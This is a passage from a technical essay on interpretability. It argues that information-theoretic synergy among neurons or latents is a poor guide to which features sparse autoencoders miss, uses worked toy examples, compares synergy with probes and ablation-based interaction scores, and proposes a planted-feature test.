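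Synergy would not help settle whether networks have such a space. A plain sum of two independent variables already produces a lot of synergy, as the noise example in the section on estimation showed. High synergy among latents about the error would therefore be consistent with either of Claflin's terms. The second model at least measures those terms separately.

### A linear feature with high synergy

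The inference from synergy to a missed feature also fails in the opposite direction. Take two neurons with activations

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n + e,$$

where *s* is the feature, *n* is a disturbance that affects both neurons, and *e* is a little noise. All three are independent and Gaussian, with variances of 1, 9 and 0.01. Neuron 1 carries 0.08 bits about *s* because the disturbance drowns it out. Neuron 2 carries none. Together they carry 3.33 bits, so MMI gives about 3.25 bits of synergy. So does every other non-negative measure, because one of the neurons carries no information by itself.

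A search for distributed features would rank this pair very highly, but a linear probe would easily find the feature, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ equals *s* − *e*, which has a correlation of 0.995 with it. The feature isn't encoded across both neurons either, since a change in *s* affects only neuron 1. Neuron 2 is useful because subtracting its activation removes the disturbance. If *s* and *n* were both sparse, an SAE could learn a direction for each, and synergy would then reveal nothing that the SAE had missed.

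Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that the sources are the sum and difference of the neurons, also removes the synergy. The difference then carries nearly all the information, and every non-negative measure gives less than 0.001 bits of synergy.

Rotating the activations, encoder and dictionary together leaves the SAE loss unchanged, so which features an SAE can represent, and at what loss, doesn't depend on the neurons' axes. But such a rotation can reduce the synergy between a pair of neurons from 3.25 bits to almost zero. Synergy therefore cannot be a general guide to where SAEs fail. It could at most track SAE recovery in networks whose axes have some special relation to their features.

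### Four values at the corners of a square

It is unclear whether there is any synergy in a feature whose four equally likely values lie at the corners of a square. If the square's sides are parallel to the two neurons' axes, each neuron holds one of two independent bits. This is the two-bit copy, for which BROJA gives no synergy, *I*<sub>sx</sub> gives 0.415 bits, and *I*<sub>min</sub> and MMI give 1 bit.

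Rotating the square by 45 degrees puts its corners on the axes. Each neuron then takes three values and carries 1.5 of the 2 bits. BROJA, *I*<sub>min</sub> and *I*<sub>sx</sub> all give zero synergy, and MMI gives half a bit. Of these four measures, only BROJA gives the same synergy before and after the rotation.

An SAE can represent the square without particular difficulty. One latent per corner reconstructs every point exactly, as with the XOR patterns in the opening section, and incurs a lower sparsity penalty than latents along the axes. The square is also not a genuinely two-dimensional feature under Engels and colleagues' definition, because its two coordinates are independent. A researcher who used MMI would still report that half of the information is synergistic.

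### Missed features without synergy

An SAE can also miss a feature that is stored redundantly. Suppose a feature moves the activation by a distance *a* at right angles to all the other features, and the dictionary has a latent of unit length in that direction. With the loss given at the start, the best activation *z* for this latent minimises

$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z ,$$

which gives *z* = *a* − λ/2, or zero if *a* is no greater than λ/2. The SAE therefore understates every feature and drops weak ones completely.

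Now suppose a binary feature adds 0.1 to each of 100 neurons that are otherwise constant. The distance is 0.1 × √100 = 1, so an SAE with λ = 2.5 leaves the feature out. A search for high synergy would miss it too. The feature can be read from any one of the 100 neurons, so the information is fully redundant, with no synergy.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that interference makes features shrink more when their dimensions overlap with more of the other features, and that some vanish. In one of its examples, the most active feature has a true strength of 1.0, but the SAE's strongest activation is 0.5 and belongs to a different feature.

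SAEs can miss many ordinary linear features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Three kinds of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth kind recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. Synergy among the 100 units depends only on the activations, so it couldn't have predicted which kind of SAE would succeed.

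### Synergy among latents and with the error

The calculations for absorption and the yellow shovel suggest a better use of synergy, with latents as the sources and a known property of the text as the target. High synergy would then mean that the dictionary doesn't isolate the property in one latent. This would be hard in practice, because an SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs. Estimating the joint effect of a pair can also require a lot of text. If two latents are each active on one token in a thousand, independently, they are active together on only one token in a million.

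Another option is to use all the latents as one source and the reconstruction error as the other. Writing *Z* for the latents and *E* for the error, the information that the error adds is

$$I(S;E\,|\,Z) = \mathrm{Un}_E + \mathrm{Syn} .$$

The sum of the error's unique information and the synergy is the same under every redundancy measure. A feature that appears only in the error contributes to the unique information, and a feature that requires both sources contributes to the synergy. Anyone looking for missed features wants to find both kinds, so there is no reason to single out synergy.

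In the two-neuron example, suppose a dictionary keeps only the pair's main direction of variation, which accounts for 97.4% of the variance. The reconstruction carries 0.02 bits about *s*, the error carries 2.35, and together they carry 3.33, so the error adds 3.31 bits. This correctly shows that the dictionary has lost nearly everything about the feature, but less than a third of the 3.31 bits is synergy. Because exact activations usually identify the input, a more practical version for a real network would compare how well a simple classifier predicts the target from the latents and from the full activations.

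*SynCo* (2026) connects synergy to a different kind of residual, in models that combine two modalities such as images and text. It subtracts a linear prediction from the combined representation and proves that the remainder adds at least as much information about the task as the total synergy. The proof assumes that the linear prediction contains none of the synergy. The paper gives evidence that this assumption holds for its own trained encoder, but it doesn't hold in general. In the two-neuron example, the linear combination *x*₁ − *x*₂ contains practically all of the synergy.

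*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE latents to measure superposition, not synergy. It calculates each latent's share of the total activation, converts the entropy of these shares into an effective number of features, and divides that by the number of neurons. In toy models, the result had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. The method needs no target, but it can't help find features that the SAE misses, because they don't enter the count.

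### Probes, interaction scores and ablation

When the target is labelled, probes are the obvious alternative to partial information decomposition. A linear probe solves the two-neuron example but fails on a balanced XOR, where no linear rule classifies more than three of the four patterns correctly. A probe with a small hidden layer can learn all four. If it outperforms the linear probe on new data, that is direct evidence of nonlinear coding, whereas synergy is not. For a feature scattered over several latents, Chanin and colleagues use a linear probe restricted to a few latents and check how much the F1 score rises with each added latent.

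Unlike a linear probe, synergy can detect an XOR, because it requires no assumption about how the neurons combine. A nonlinear probe has most of the same advantage, and its accuracy on new data is easier to interpret than synergy, which has several competing definitions. PID can also show whether the information is available from each source alone, but comparing probes on single sources with probes on pairs shows much the same thing.

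Both methods can also find things the network never uses. Any two independent neurons that are each on half the time carry one bit of synergy about their own XOR, and a nonlinear probe can compute it. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs, each with an XOR that the network may never use. To show that the network uses a particular XOR, a researcher has to intervene on the neurons. If later layers depend only on the XOR, flipping one neuron should change the output, and flipping both should leave it unchanged.

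Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, build a decomposition from interventions of this kind. They replace some of a model's inputs or units with typical values and measure how much the model's error falls when they restore one of them. The size of this reduction can depend on which of the others are intact. They define a unit's unique contribution as the smallest reduction across all such choices. Redundancy is the reduction from restoring the unit alone minus the smallest reduction, and synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction from restoring the unit alone. All three are calculated from the model's loss and are not in bits.

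Older interaction scores give each pair of inputs a single signed number. Aghilar and colleagues prove that for the parity of three inputs, some of these scores are zero for every pair, while others are plus or minus a quarter, even though no pair carries information about the parity. Their decomposition gives each input a synergy of one half and no unique or redundant part.

Researchers measured synergy among ten attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier work had linked to a specific task, working out which of two people a sentence refers to. With ten heads, they could test all 1,024 combinations. Three heads had no effect or slightly harmed performance when restored alone, but had synergy scores between 0.46 and 1.02. Testing heads one at a time would have missed their contribution. This is good evidence that the model uses these heads in combination. However, each head's score depends on the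 most favourable of 512 combinations, so random variation can inflate it. It is also unclear what feature the heads encode together.

Interventions can also make subtraction look like a complex interaction. Suppose a later neuron computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ as an estimate of *s*, and ablating a neuron replaces its activation with its average, which is zero. The mean squared error is 1 with both neurons ablated, 9 with only neuron 1 intact, 10.01 with only neuron 2 intact, and 0.01 with both intact. The pair's interaction is 9 + 10.01 − 1 − 0.01 = 18, which counts as strong synergy. If one measures the later neuron's output instead of its squared error, the interaction is zero, as it should be for a plain difference.

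Joint ablation is most useful for the redundant features that a synergy search misses. If a feature has a hundred copies, deleting just one has no effect, but deleting them all removes the feature.

### A test with planted features

No published study appears to have directly compared synergy scores with the features SAEs recover. The study of the synergistic core in language models cannot substitute for this comparison, because its target variable was the heads' own future activity. The closest work is by Aghilar and colleagues, but it does not involve SAEs.

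A controlled test could plant known features in artificial activations, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but encode them in several ways. Planting an XOR takes care because sparsity makes it almost linear. If two carrier features are independent and each is active on 5% of inputs, both are active on only 0.25%. Their XOR is then nearly the same as "at least one is active", so a linear rule gets 99.75% of cases right. Of the 0.45 bits the carriers provide about their XOR, only 0.12 to 0.29 are synergistic. This also weakens the general case for synergy, because the sparser the features are, the less their XOR differs from something a linear method can find.

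One solution is to keep both carriers at zero except in a rare context, where each is +1 or −1 at random. The researcher measures synergy only in that context. The four resulting points are the corners of a square, so the researcher can use the same activations to test two targets, the corner and the XOR of its coordinates. The table gives the results expected from the examples above, with the carriers aligned to the neurons.

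| Planted feature | Synergy between neurons | Linear probe | Recovery by an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature on one neuron | None | Succeeds | One latent |
| Sparse signal with a shared disturbance | High | Succeeds | One latent |
| Corner of a square | 0 to 1 bit, depending on the measure | Succeeds | One latent per corner, if wide enough |
| XOR of the square's coordinates | 1 bit | Fails | No single latent, but two corner latents together |
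| Weak signal copied in many neurons | None | Succeeds | None |

The researcher would train several kinds of SAE at different widths and with different seeds, and score each feature by how well the best single latent and the best small group of latents predict it. The SAEs will miss some features just because they are rare or weak, so the planted features should vary in frequency and strength within each kind of code. Synergy would be useful if it were better than frequency, strength and the two probes at predicting which features the SAEs miss.

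Repeating the analysis after a random rotation would be a further check. The rotation leaves the best possible SAE loss unchanged but can completely change the synergy between neurons. If the SAE misses the same features but the synergy ranking is different, the ranking depended on the choice of axes. Synergy among latents should be less sensitive to that choice, so it is the better candidate for a trial on a real model. First letters in Gemma 2 2B would be a convenient target, because the labels are easy to generate and Chanin and colleagues have already shown where the latents fail.
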